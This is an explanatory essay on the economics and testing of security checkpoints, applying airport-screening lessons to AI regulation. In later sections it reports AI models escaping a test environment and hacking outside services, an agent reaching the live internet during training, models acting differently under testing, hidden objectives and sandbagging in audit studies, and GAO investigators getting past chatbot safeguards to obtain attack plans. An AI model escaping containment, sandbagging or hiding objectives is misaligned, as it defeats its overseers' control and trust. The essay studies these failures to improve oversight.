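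Attackers' movement from a guarded route or target to a less guarded one is called displacement, and it can cancel much of what a checkpoint achieves. Suppose screening prevents ten hijackings, but six of the groups responsible each carry out a kidnapping instead. If the two crimes do equal harm, screening has spared the public the harm of four attacks. If each kidnapping does twice as much harm as a hijacking, the public is worse off than before. According to NSF, the US science agency that funded some of the research, Sandler concluded that terrorists who avoided well-guarded buildings and attacked people instead may have caused fewer incidents but more suffering.

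The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found roughly one new attack of another complex kind for each hijacking prevented. A 2006 review of five studies found much the same. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime policies, gives the review's results as about six fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period studied, with no significant change in the total. But four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are not fully independent. According to a summary by Public Safety Canada, the review also found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure.

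These findings are more compatible with Landes's than they may appear. He counted every hijacking of an American airliner, and many of the hijackers were fugitives or extortionists. A fugitive who wants to reach Cuba gains nothing by assassinating an ambassador. Enders and Sandler counted only international terrorists, who wanted attention or concessions and could pursue them in several ways. Screening seems to have stopped many of the fugitives and extortionists, and diverted many of the terrorists to other kinds of attack.

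### Rules written for the last plot

In August 2006 British police arrested a group planning to blow up several airliners on their way to North America, using liquid explosives disguised as soft drinks. Within hours, airports in Britain and the United States banned almost all liquids from the cabin. That autumn they relaxed the ban to allow containers of up to about 100 millilitres that fit in one small clear bag.

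The limit had an obvious weakness. Attackers knew which method to avoid, as they had with the shoe checks that followed an attempted bombing in 2001. In December 2009 a man boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb in his underwear, and in October 2010 terrorists sent bombs inside printers as air freight, so that no passenger had to carry them. Changing methods takes a terrorist group some time and effort, while the rule against the old method applies to every passenger for years.

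One argument for continuing to screen for known methods is that an old method becomes attractive again as soon as officers stop looking for it. Closing a known route also forces attackers to develop a new plan, which takes longer than using an existing one and may not work as well. The Detroit bomb, for example, burned instead of exploding, and people on board overpowered the man carrying it. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes defensive measures as ways to raise the cost of an attack or reduce its chance of success.

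Which side is right depends on how good the attackers' next option is. Suppose a group's best plan has a 50 per cent chance of killing 200 people. If its next best plan has a 40 per cent chance of doing the same, closing the first route prevents 20 expected deaths, not 100. If the next best plan has only a 5 per cent chance, closing the first route prevents 90. A rule against the last plot is therefore valuable if the plotters had found an unusually easy route, but achieves very little if many other routes are as easy.

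Better equipment can close a route without a public rule against using it. Some British airports now have scanners that can examine liquids inside a bag, and these airports allow containers of up to two litres. Police used surveillance to break up the 2006 plot before anyone had reached an airport, and that surveillance would have been just as useful if the group had chosen a different kind of bomb.

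### Why a checkpoint should be hard to predict

Defenders who cannot guard everything can avoid revealing where the gap is. Imagine a site with two gates and one team of guards. A successful attack through the first gate would cause a loss of 4, and one through the second a loss of 1. An attack on the guarded gate causes no loss. The attacker has watched long enough to know how often the team guards each gate, but does not know which one it will guard today.

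If the team always stands at the first gate, the attacker uses the second and the loss is 1. If the team instead stands at the first gate with probability q, an attack there causes an expected loss of 4(1 − q), and an attack on the second gate causes an expected loss of q. The attacker will choose the gate with the larger expected loss, so the team does best by making the two equal. That happens when q is 0.8, with an expected loss of 0.8 at either gate.

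| Time at the first gate | Expected loss from attacking the first gate | Expected loss from attacking the second gate | What the attacker can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The team has cut the expected loss by a fifth without hiring anyone. The reduction is larger when the gates matter equally. If the loss were 4 at both, a team that never moved would leave an expected loss of 4, while one that chose its gate by coin toss each morning would reduce it to 2. But moving around isn't enough by itself. As the bottom rows of the table show, a team that split its time evenly between the original two gates would do worse than one that never left the first.

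This defence depends on hiding where the team is today. The guards could safely publish the 80 per cent figure, since the calculation already assumes that the attacker knows it. But an attacker who can see the team in time to change plans will wait until it is at the second gate, then attack the first and cause a loss of 4, so a team that never moves is safer against that attacker.

The police at Los Angeles International Airport had a larger version of this problem. In Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport*, a researcher explained that six roads lead into the airport, which had eight terminals. The police had too few officers to put a checkpoint on every road at all times and too few dogs to patrol every terminal. In August 2007 the police began using ARMOR, a program that researchers at the University of Southern California had developed with them.

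ARMOR models security as a game in which the police first choose how likely they are to visit each place, and attackers study those probabilities before choosing a target. It allows for several kinds of attacker with different aims. It calculates the best probabilities and uses them to draw up a random timetable, so that more important places get more visits but none is predictably unguarded. Officers can change the timetable when they have information that is not in the program, and the program warns them if their changes make the patrols too easy to predict. The Federal Air Marshal Service later tried a related program to decide which international flights its marshals should take.

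Attacks on any one airport are so rare that nobody can say whether ARMOR has prevented one. Its designers can calculate how well an attacker would do against a given timetable, but the result is only as accurate as their estimates of how much harm each attack would do.

An AI regulator with too few staff to retest a model after every change could use the same idea. It could retest after a random selection of changes, picking the riskier ones more often. The developer would then have to prepare every change as if examiners might choose it. Secret test questions help in a similar way, because developers cannot tune a model to pass questions they have never seen. This is a good reason to keep the questions in the government's cyber benchmark classified. But it does not justify hiding the rules about who must submit a model and what happens if the model does badly, just as the guards did not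 need to hide their 80 per cent.

### Routes round a release check

If a screened AI model refuses to help someone, they can try another model. The federal framework doesn't cover models with published weights, and an American law has little power over a developer in China. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose most secure model did badly in CAISI's jailbreaking test, publishes its weights. The substitute need not be very good. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI writes that malicious groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models" and can gain a real advantage from capable mid-tier ones. OpenAI uses this to argue against confining advanced cyber abilities to a few selected organisations. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells those abilities, but the premise is sound.

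Screening the best models prevents only the harm they would add to what attackers can already do with unscreened ones. If unscreened models match them after nine months, for example, screening has delayed that harm by nine months. The delay can still be valuable if banks and hospitals use it to repair their software.

Another way round a checkpoint is to modify the model after it has been checked. Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it, and even a model that stays on its developer's computers may gain new abilities from further training or from a connection to new tools. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if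 new connections make it riskier. The rule is sensible, but the company will usually be the first to know about a change and the one to decide whether it matters.

A model can also do harm before anyone proposes to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations during evaluations.

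OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. OpenAI also admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models could use tools. A guard who always stands at the first gate leaves a similar gap. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

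The new defences did not cover everything. On 20 September an AI agent that was supposed to be training on a stored copy of the web reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not get online and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). During the pause, which lasted until 1 October, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. The company conceded that it would be hard to make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or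 nuclear power.

Use inside a company sometimes reveals what the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways when staff tried it out. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the persistence that had helped the model disprove a mathematical conjecture also gave it more chances to do things its users did not want. OpenAI suspended access, used the failures to design new tests and later let some staff use the model again. Limited internal use in effect screened the model better than the existing tests, but it also exposed the company to whatever the model did in the meantime. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which would make a good result weak evidence of how it will behave at other times.

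A strict release check could make the internal danger worse. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies doubted whether their strongest models could ever be released safely. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that did so would avoid the release check but could still use the model to write its software and build the next model. The risk would move from the public product to the laboratory, much as terrorists turned from hijacking to kidnapping. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

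### Which routes a regime could close

Governments have the best chance of closing the internal route, because few companies train frontier models and officials know which ones they are. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside those companies and require checks before internal use. Developers have started to introduce similar checks themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves between stages. A law could make such reviews compulsory and let outsiders attend them. But the Hugging Face breach happened during testing, before a review for internal use would have taken place. Inspectors would therefore also have to examine the environment where a company trains and tests its models.

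Later changes to a model are harder to police, but a regulator could manage them reasonably well if the model stays on the developer's computers. It could require developers to report significant changes, with penalties for leaving any out, and could retest some at random. Congress could also require American developers to submit a model for testing before they publish its weights. The case for doing so depends on what is already available. Blocking an open model that is no more capable than one people can download from abroad would burden its developer but hardly inconvenience an attacker.

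An American release check can't stop attackers from using foreign models. The government could seek agreements with other countries, and it could require companies to guard their weights against theft so that the strongest models don't end up abroad. Beyond that, it would do better to put safeguards at the steps attackers must take whichever model they use, if any. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, so suppliers can check who is ordering them. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network needs a flaw to exploit, and the hospital can repair that flaw.

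## Testing whether the screeners catch anything

A check on a route achieves little unless it catches the attackers who take that route. Real attacks are too rare to show whether it does. If an airport faces one attacker in twenty years, that single case isn't enough to tell whether its screeners stop nine attackers in ten or only one. Investigators therefore run covert tests in which they pose as attackers.

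### How a covert test works

A tester chooses a fake threat, such as a harmless block that looks like an explosive on a scanner, and hides it in a bag or under clothing. The tester then joins the queue like any other passenger. If an officer finds the fake threat, the tester shows identification and the test ends. If nobody finds it, the tester notes what happened at each step.

These notes can be more useful than the score because they can show why the block got through. The scanner may have failed to raise an alarm, an officer may have cleared the alarm without a proper search, or everyone may have followed rules that did not cover that hiding place. Whether to retrain officers, replace the scanner or change the rules depends on which of these happened. A laboratory trial of the scanner would reveal only the first failure.

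Covert tests measure detection but not false alarms. An officer who spent ten minutes searching every passenger by hand would pass nearly every test but bring the airport to a halt. The detection rate is therefore much more informative alongside the false-alarm rate. This is easy to measure because nearly every passenger is harmless, so the airport only has to count how many its officers stop.

Measuring a detection rate of around 80 per cent to within five percentage points takes about 250 tests at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A screen would have to catch 59 fakes in a row before testers could be equally confident that it catches at least 95 per cent of them. Showing that a screen is very bad takes far fewer tests.

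### Sixty-seven misses in seventy tests

In 2015, testers from the DHS inspector general's office tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through checkpoints at dozens of the busiest American airports. ABC News reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) that TSA officers failed 67 of the 70 tests. In one, a tester set off a metal detector, and the officer who patted him down did not find the fake bomb taped to his back.

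The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests* reports that officials confirmed the results to CNN. Jeh Johnson, then the secretary of homeland security, would not confirm them. GBH's *Head of TSA reassigned after tests reveal security failures* (2015) reports that he called the results classified, reassigned the TSA's acting head and ordered retraining. He also complained that such numbers "never look good" out of context, according to The Week's *TSA chief replaced after dismal airport security findings*.

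Johnson had a point about context, but the TSA's result was poor even allowing for the small sample. If the 70 tests had been a random sample of smuggling attempts, the true detection rate would probably lie between 1 and 12 per cent, and even 12 per cent would be dismal. The sample was not random, because the testers knew the equipment and procedures and could choose the hiding places most likely to work. Most attackers know less, so the TSA would probably catch more than 4 per cent of them. However, a patient group could still learn a good deal by flying often and watching what officers do.

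Scores also vary with the airport and with what the testers hide, so a single national figure can obscure large differences. In 2007 *USA Today* reported, citing a classified TSA document, that screeners had missed about 75 per cent of fake bombs and bomb parts in Los Angeles, 60 per cent at Chicago's O'Hare and 20 per cent in San Francisco. The TSA replied that it had made its tests harder and that some of the parts were as small as a pen cap.

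The tests also don't measure deterrence, because testers don't face prison if they are caught, as attackers do. The would-be hijackers whom screening deterred in 1973 did not know how often screeners missed things, and publishing a very poor score could weaken deterrence. If attackers believed they had a 95 per cent chance of getting through, an attempt would be worthwhile for anyone who wanted to succeed more than about a twentieth as much as they wanted to avoid failing. An agency therefore has a good reason to keep its scores secret, at least until it has fixed the problems the testers found.

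The inspector general's testers tested the screeners again in 2017. The public summary gave no failure rate and reported only problems with officers' performance, the equipment and the procedures. When ABC News asked someone familiar with the results whether the failure rate was about 80 per cent, the person said that was in the ballpark. That would mean detection had risen from about 4 per cent to about 20. The TSA may have improved that much, or the second round of tests may have been easier. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know whether the testers hid the same things in the same places.

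Finding a weakness doesn't reduce risk unless somebody fixes it. GAO reported in April 2019 that the TSA's own testers had referred nine weaknesses for repair since 2015, and that by September 2018 the agency had not formally resolved any of them. In some cases it had taken up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. GAO attributed the delays partly to a lack of deadlines. Officials may have made some improvements before closing the files, but the TSA could not show that its covert tests had led to any completed repairs.

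### False threats on the X-ray screen

Covert tests need people, travel and planning, so an agency can run only a limited number. With threat-image projection, it can run thousands. Software adds a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the officer presses a button if they notice it. The officer then sees a message that the threat was fake, and the bag moves on. An officer who misses the picture is also notified.

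Suppose an officer looks at 1,000 bags in a shift, and the software adds a fake threat to one in 100. The officer faces ten tests a day and about 2,000 a year. That is enough for a supervisor to estimate the officer's detection rate to within about two percentage points, and to see whether it falls late in a shift or is lower for bombs than for guns.

The false images may also make officers better at finding real threats. In a 2005 experiment published in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent. People who almost never find anything become quicker to decide that nothing is there. Real bombs are far rarer than one bag in 100, so without the false images, officers would almost never see one.

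The FAA had begun installing this software before the September 11 attacks. Officials switched it off afterwards because they feared it would cause delays and panic, and the TSA brought it back in 2003 with a library of about 2,400 images. Switching it off was understandable so soon after the attacks, but it was probably a mistake given how bored screeners can get.

Projected images test only how well an officer reads an X-ray. They could not have revealed the failed pat-down of 2015, because the fake bomb was on the tester's back and never went through the machine. The images also show only the kinds of threat in the library, while a competent plotter will look for something that isn't in it. An agency therefore needs both projection, to track thousands of officers, and covert tests, to look for weaknesses the library doesn't cover.

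### Machines that went into service untested

The TSA's explosives trace portals, known as puffers, were booths that blew short bursts of air at a passenger and analysed the loosened particles for explosives. Chechen suicide bombers had destroyed two Russian airliners in August 2004, and the TSA wanted a way to find bombs under clothing. According to a 2009 GAO report, tests of earlier models in 2004 and 2005 had suggested that the machines did not work reliably in airports. The TSA began installing them in January 2006 without first showing that the latest models were more reliable.

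The TSA stopped installing the puffers in June because they kept breaking down, partly because airports are dirtier and more humid than laboratories. By then it had bought 207 of them at about $160,000 each and installed 101 at 36 airports, and it later removed them. A few months' trial at two or three airports would have exposed the problem for a small part of the cost. Officials had argued that the threat was too urgent to wait, but the machines gave no protection while they were out of order.

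The puffer was based on sound chemistry, unlike the ADE 651, which a British businessman named James McCormick sold to Iraq as a bomb detector. The device was a plastic handle with a swivelling aerial and no power source. He had adapted it from a novelty golf-ball finder that sold for about $20. Users were supposed to insert a card for the substance they wanted to find and walk until the aerial swung towards it. A laboratory examined one card for the BBC and found only the kind of tag that shops use to stop theft.

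Such a device can do well in a demonstration because its aerial swings at the slightest tilt of the hand, and people tilt their hands without noticing when they know or suspect where the target is. In a blind test, nobody present knows where the target is. Somebody hides an explosive in one of ten identical boxes and then stays away while the operator picks a box. Over 20 rounds, guessing would produce about two correct answers, and a working detector should produce many more. In 2002, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran a blind test on a similar device and found that it performed no better than chance.

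Iraq's interior ministry nevertheless spent tens of millions of dollars on the ADE 651, and soldiers and police used it at checkpoints across Baghdad. In November 2009 *The New York Times* described what amounted to a covert test. A guard and a driver who worked for the newspaper drove two rifles and ammunition through nine checkpoints where police were using the device, and no one found the weapons. Nine tests are very few, but a device that caught 28 per cent of weapons would miss nine in a row only about one time in twenty.

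On 25 October 2009, bombers drove two vehicles full of explosives into central Baghdad and killed more than 150 people. They had to pass through a city full of checkpoints that relied on the device. Nobody knows how many lives proper searches would have saved, since bombs also get past dogs and careful officers. But soldiers who trusted the device waved through cars they might otherwise have searched. The device was worse than theatre because it replaced checks that could have worked.

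A London court convicted McCormick of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to ten years in prison. The judge said that the device had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries. Although the device was publicly known to be useless, Iraqi forces kept using it for three more years. The prime minister ordered its withdrawal in July 2016, after a truck bomb killed more than 300 people in the Karrada district of Baghdad.

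### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

The safeguards on an AI model can fail the way a puffer can, working well in the developer's trials but badly with the public. In the spring of 2026 GAO tested for this by posing as ordinary customers. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), came out on 18 November.

GAO's investigators worked with experts to choose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two of the four most-used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to each scenario. In every case, their requests triggered safeguards, which refused the request, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators bypassed them with common techniques and had a usable plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through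 research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO did not disclose its methods or which chatbot had produced which plan.

GAO decided in advance when to stop each test. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a test would end when the chatbot gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Brinsa adds that GAO called information viable if somebody could probably carry out a plan based on it, which is a lower bar than saying the attack would succeed. These rules make the result much easier to interpret, because the investigators could not keep trying for weeks and then report a success.

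GAO tested each chatbot only once, so the results can't show which company has the best safeguards. But its team succeeded with all four, and a team with a 47 per cent chance of success each time would do that only about one time in twenty. The true chance for a team like this one is therefore probably higher. Like the airport tests, GAO's tests did not measure how many harmless users the safeguards turn away or how many attackers never try.

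All four companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, have several layers of protection and have improved their safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News. They also disputed parts of the report, and Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) gives two of their objections. One was that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have found the same material. The other, from Grok's maker SpaceXAI, was that GAO had used a paid American account, which the company said has a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules.

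The second objection is fairly weak, because somebody planning an attack in the United States can buy a subscription too, although paying leaves a record that might help the police. The first is much stronger. GAO itself notes in its summary of *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* that the information was not new. In its view, the chatbots' contribution was to assemble that information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months".

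That saving could matter a great deal, because some people would give up during weeks of research, and a long search gives the police more time to notice them. But nobody did the same job without a chatbot, so "weeks or months" is an estimate. GAO could test it by giving a second team of investigators the same scenarios and time limit, with a search engine instead of a chatbot, and asking experts to judge both teams' plans without knowing who wrote them. If the second team did nearly as well, these safeguards would be preventing very little harm even when they worked.

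OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policies, according to Brinsa. That is a failure rate of less than 1 per cent, yet the investigators still got a usable plan. The two results are compatible. If each response had an independent 3 in 325 chance of failing, someone who collected 325 responses would have a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one bad one. Real errors aren't independent, and a response can be acceptable by itself but dangerous as part of a longer conversation. A company should therefore measure how often a persistent user succeeds, as well as how often a single answer fails.

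Raw Story reports that one company locked GAO's account, but only after its chatbot had provided the information. A late alarm is more useful for a chatbot than at an airport, where an alarm that sounds after the aircraft has left is nearly worthless. An attacker who has a plan must still buy materials and travel, and the company could alert the police in the meantime. The attacker may also be unable to carry out the plan. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help.

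The results describe the chatbots as they were in the spring, and only another test can show whether the later improvements worked. Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator who asked for the tests, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one of her first hearings will be about AI risks. She could ask GAO to repeat the two scenarios under the same stopping rule, which would avoid the uncertainty left by the airport tests of 2015 and 2017.

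### The charge that red-teaming was theatre

AI companies run similar tests before releasing a model. In red-teaming, people or other AI models play the attacker and try to make the model misbehave. The developer usually organises the exercise, so it isn't covert in the way an airport test is. The model gets no warning, though it may recognise that it is being tested.

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and relied on it heavily. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether red-teaming deserved that trust or was security theatre. They surveyed the research and closely examined six exercises. Five were companies' tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude, and the sixth was a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference.

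The exercises had little in common beyond the name. Some covered particular dangers to national security, while others covered anything "harmful". Some companies handpicked experts and gave them plenty of time, while others hired crowds of online workers for short sessions. The crowds tended to return to whatever kind of bad answer was easiest to get, so the harder risks might go untested. There was no standard for what to report, and only half of the exercises led to published examples of what had gone wrong. Just one developer released its full set of 38,961 attacks.

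Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as a remedy for every risk "verge[s] on security theater", but they thought that it could be valuable and that companies might be using it well in private. They did not measure whether red-teaming made any model safer, so they did not show that it had no effect. They did show that outsiders could not tell whether it worked, and that officials were treating it as a solution when basic questions about it were still open. The executive order did not specify who should do the testing, what they should look for or what should happen if they found it.

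They proposed questions for testers to settle beforehand, including which version of the model they are testing, what threat they have in mind, what counts as success and how much time they have. Afterwards, the testers should say who will fix each problem and how anyone will check the fix. GAO's covert tests do well on the first part of this list, since GAO named the threats, defined success and limited the time. They do worse on the second part, since the companies say they have strengthened their safeguards but no outsider has published a check.

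Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Testing by people outside the companies has spread since 2024, partly through CAISI's agreements with developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index ranks OpenAI first for assessing risks because the company runs a broader set of evaluations and works with a variety of outside testers. It gives xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for safety overall, so practice remains very uneven.

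The complaint about disclosure now applies more to the government than to the companies. There are more tests than in 2024, and they are probably better, but the public still has trouble finding out what they catch because CAISI's public reports are paused and the federal review is secret.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Neither red-teaming nor GAO's method can show how many problems the testers missed. If a red team finds four faults in a model, the model may have four faults or forty. Airports solve this with the projected image, because the software records where it put the gun. AI researchers can do much the same by training a flaw into a model and asking other people to find it.

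Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran an exercise of this kind at Anthropic. They invented 52 strange preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and taught a model that the automated grader used in its training had them. They then trained the model to satisfy those preferences whether or not this served the user, for example by adding chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong, and not to reveal that it was doing so. Four teams had up to three days to find the flaw without being told what it was.

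Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it failed. Only one team had such limited access, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But it matters for outside testers, because Feffer and colleagues found that even expert red teams mostly had the same limited access. If an examiner finds nothing after only exchanging messages with a model, that may be much weaker evidence than finding nothing after studying its weights and training data.

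Researchers can also use a planted flaw to test automated examiners, which can repeat the search many times. Later in 2025, Anthropic had an AI agent examine the same model. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of its attempts, and in 42 per cent when a second system pooled the findings of many parallel searches. These detection rates are low, and today's agents would probably do better, but hardly any other method of examining AI models has produced a measured detection rate.

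The exercise left a large gap because the teams knew that something was wrong with the model, so it could not test whether they would raise a false alarm about a sound one. Taylor and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means that a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. One team prepared five models, only some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those but could not do so reliably. A little extra training brought out the abilities that the sandbagging models were hiding, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an examiner who took any improvement as proof of sandbagging would have wrongly accused some honest models.

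A regulator could make this routine by adding a few prepared models, some flawed and some sound, to the ones its examiners assess each year, without telling them which models were prepared. There are so few frontier models that the examiners might guess, and somebody would have to pay to train the prepared ones. Collecting enough results would also take several years, or several teams working on the same models. The regulator would then have a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for its examiners, though only for the kinds of flaw that somebody had thought to plant.

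## Weighing the costs of screening against the risk it removes

Even a screen that catches most threats can cost more than the harm it prevents. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, have calculated whether many American security measures are worth the money. Nobody can predict how often terrorists will attack, so Mueller and Stewart work out how often attacks would have to happen for a measure to pay for itself. Readers can then judge whether attacks are that common.

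### The break-even calculation

In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) explain the method with the example of a dangerous bend in a road. Before building a crash barrier, an engineer needs to know how many cars crash there each year, how much harm a crash does and what share of that harm the barrier would prevent. Multiplying the three gives the barrier's yearly benefit, which the engineer can compare with its yearly cost.

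For a security measure, let p be the number of attacks expected each year without it, L the loss from each attack, R the risk reduction and C the yearly cost. The measure pays if

p·L·R > C

and it breaks even when p = C / (L·R).

Suppose screening costs $11.8 billion a year, close to the TSA's yearly cost, an attack would cost $50 billion, and screening removes half the risk. Screening then saves an average of $25 billion for each attack that would otherwise have succeeded, so it breaks even at 0.47 such attacks a year, or about one every two years. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, the break-even rate rises to 2.4 attacks a year.

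The $50 billion estimate comes from Stewart and Mueller's *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (2013). They put the cost of the September 11 attacks at up to $200 billion, most of it from damage to the wider economy. A single aircraft flown into a major building might cost $100 billion at worst, or about $10 billion if the attack resembled the one on the Pentagon, so they chose $50 billion as a figure between the two.

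### Cockpit doors, air marshals and body scanners

Airlines had to fit hardened cockpit doors by April 2003. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compared the doors with air marshals, armed officers who travel on some flights. They assumed that without new security there would be another September 11 every ten years, killing an average of 300 people a year. They estimated that the doors, which cost about $40 million a year, removed a sixth of that risk, saving 50 lives a year at $800,000 each. Air marshals cost $900 million a year and, by the same estimate, saved five lives a year at $180 million each. American regulators are usually reluctant to spend more than $10 million to save a life.

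The estimate of a sixth was little more than a guess. Stewart and Mueller assumed that checks before boarding removed half the risk, and divided the other half equally between the doors, air marshals, and passengers and crew who fight back. They then cut the marshals' share by 90 per cent, because marshals are on few flights. But the doors are so cheap that they would still meet the $10 million limit if they removed only 1.33 per cent of the risk. With a loss of $50 billion and the estimate of a sixth, the doors would break even at about one attack in 200 years.

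The 2013 paper applied the break-even method to three further defences against hijackers: a light barrier that the crew puts up whenever a pilot opens the cockpit door in flight, a programme that trains volunteer pilots to carry guns, and the air marshals, whose cost had risen to $1.2 billion a year. The table also includes body scanner results from *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners* (Stewart and Mueller, 2011), which deals with bombs instead of hijackings.

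| Measure | Yearly cost | Loss per attack | Risk reduction | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary cockpit barriers | $13.5 million | $50 billion | 5% | One in 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | $50 billion | 2% | One in 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | $50 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year |
| Body scanners | $1.2 billion | $26 billion | 7.5% | One every 20 months |

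These risk reductions look small because Stewart and Mueller measure them against a world with no security at all. They estimate that the other defences already stop 93 of every 100 hijackings that would succeed in that world. The barrier stops about five of the remaining seven, and air marshals stop fewer than one. Marshals stop so few because they are on perhaps one flight in ten, even though the calculation assumes that they always succeed when aboard. On these figures, the marshals pay for themselves only if a plot that would defeat every other defence occurs about once every four years. There has been no successful terrorist attack on an American airliner since 2001.

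The scanner estimate is more doubtful. Stewart and Mueller gave scanners an even chance of stopping a bomber at each of three stages: getting a bomb on board, using a reliable detonator and carrying enough explosive. Only one in eight of the plots that got past the older defences would therefore succeed. Those odds were probably too generous to the scanners, given that checkpoints with scanners missed 67 of 70 fake threats in 2015. Even with those odds, Stewart and Mueller could be 90 per cent sure that the scanners were worth the money only if there would otherwise be between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year from American airports.

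Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, assessed the whole checkpoint. They assumed 0.15 attempted bombings a year and a loss of $25 billion from each successful one. They estimated that each dollar spent on checkpoints to catch bombers returned 15 cents in benefits, compared with two cents for air marshals and 69 cents for the FBI and police. PreCheck did best because it saved the TSA money and spared passengers trouble worth up to $3 billion a year.

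### Deterrence, fear and extreme losses

The figure of 15 cents leaves out deterrence. Stewart and Mueller based their estimate of 0.15 attacks a year on the shoe bomber of 2001 and the underwear bomber of 2009, who both tried despite existing security. Without checkpoints there would probably be more attempts. To allow for this, they attributed half of each measure's cost to deterrence and compared only the other half with the attacks the measure would catch. But screening may deter far more attackers than it catches, as it seems to have done with hijackers in 1973.

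If checkpoints deter ten bombings for every one they catch, the paper's other figures imply a total benefit of about $1.4 billion a year. The share of checkpoint spending aimed at bombers costs $1.75 billion, so each dollar spent would return 82 cents. That is well above the 33 cents that Stewart and Mueller accept as a minimum because the estimates are so uncertain. Displacement would lower the benefit, since the public gains little if a deterred bomber attacks a railway station instead. The case against air marshals is therefore much stronger than the case against checkpoints.

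Another objection is that terrorism is especially costly in a democracy because officials have to respond to the fear it causes. Mueller and Stewart report this argument in an article comparing terrorism with drowning in the bath. Some of this cost is already in L, which includes lost tourism and business. A study for the Department of Homeland Security also suggested doubling the value of a life, to about $14 million, for deaths that people particularly dread. But a higher L doesn't strengthen the case for a measure that reduces neither the risk nor the fear. Passengers can't see most air marshals, so the marshals probably do little to reduce fear.

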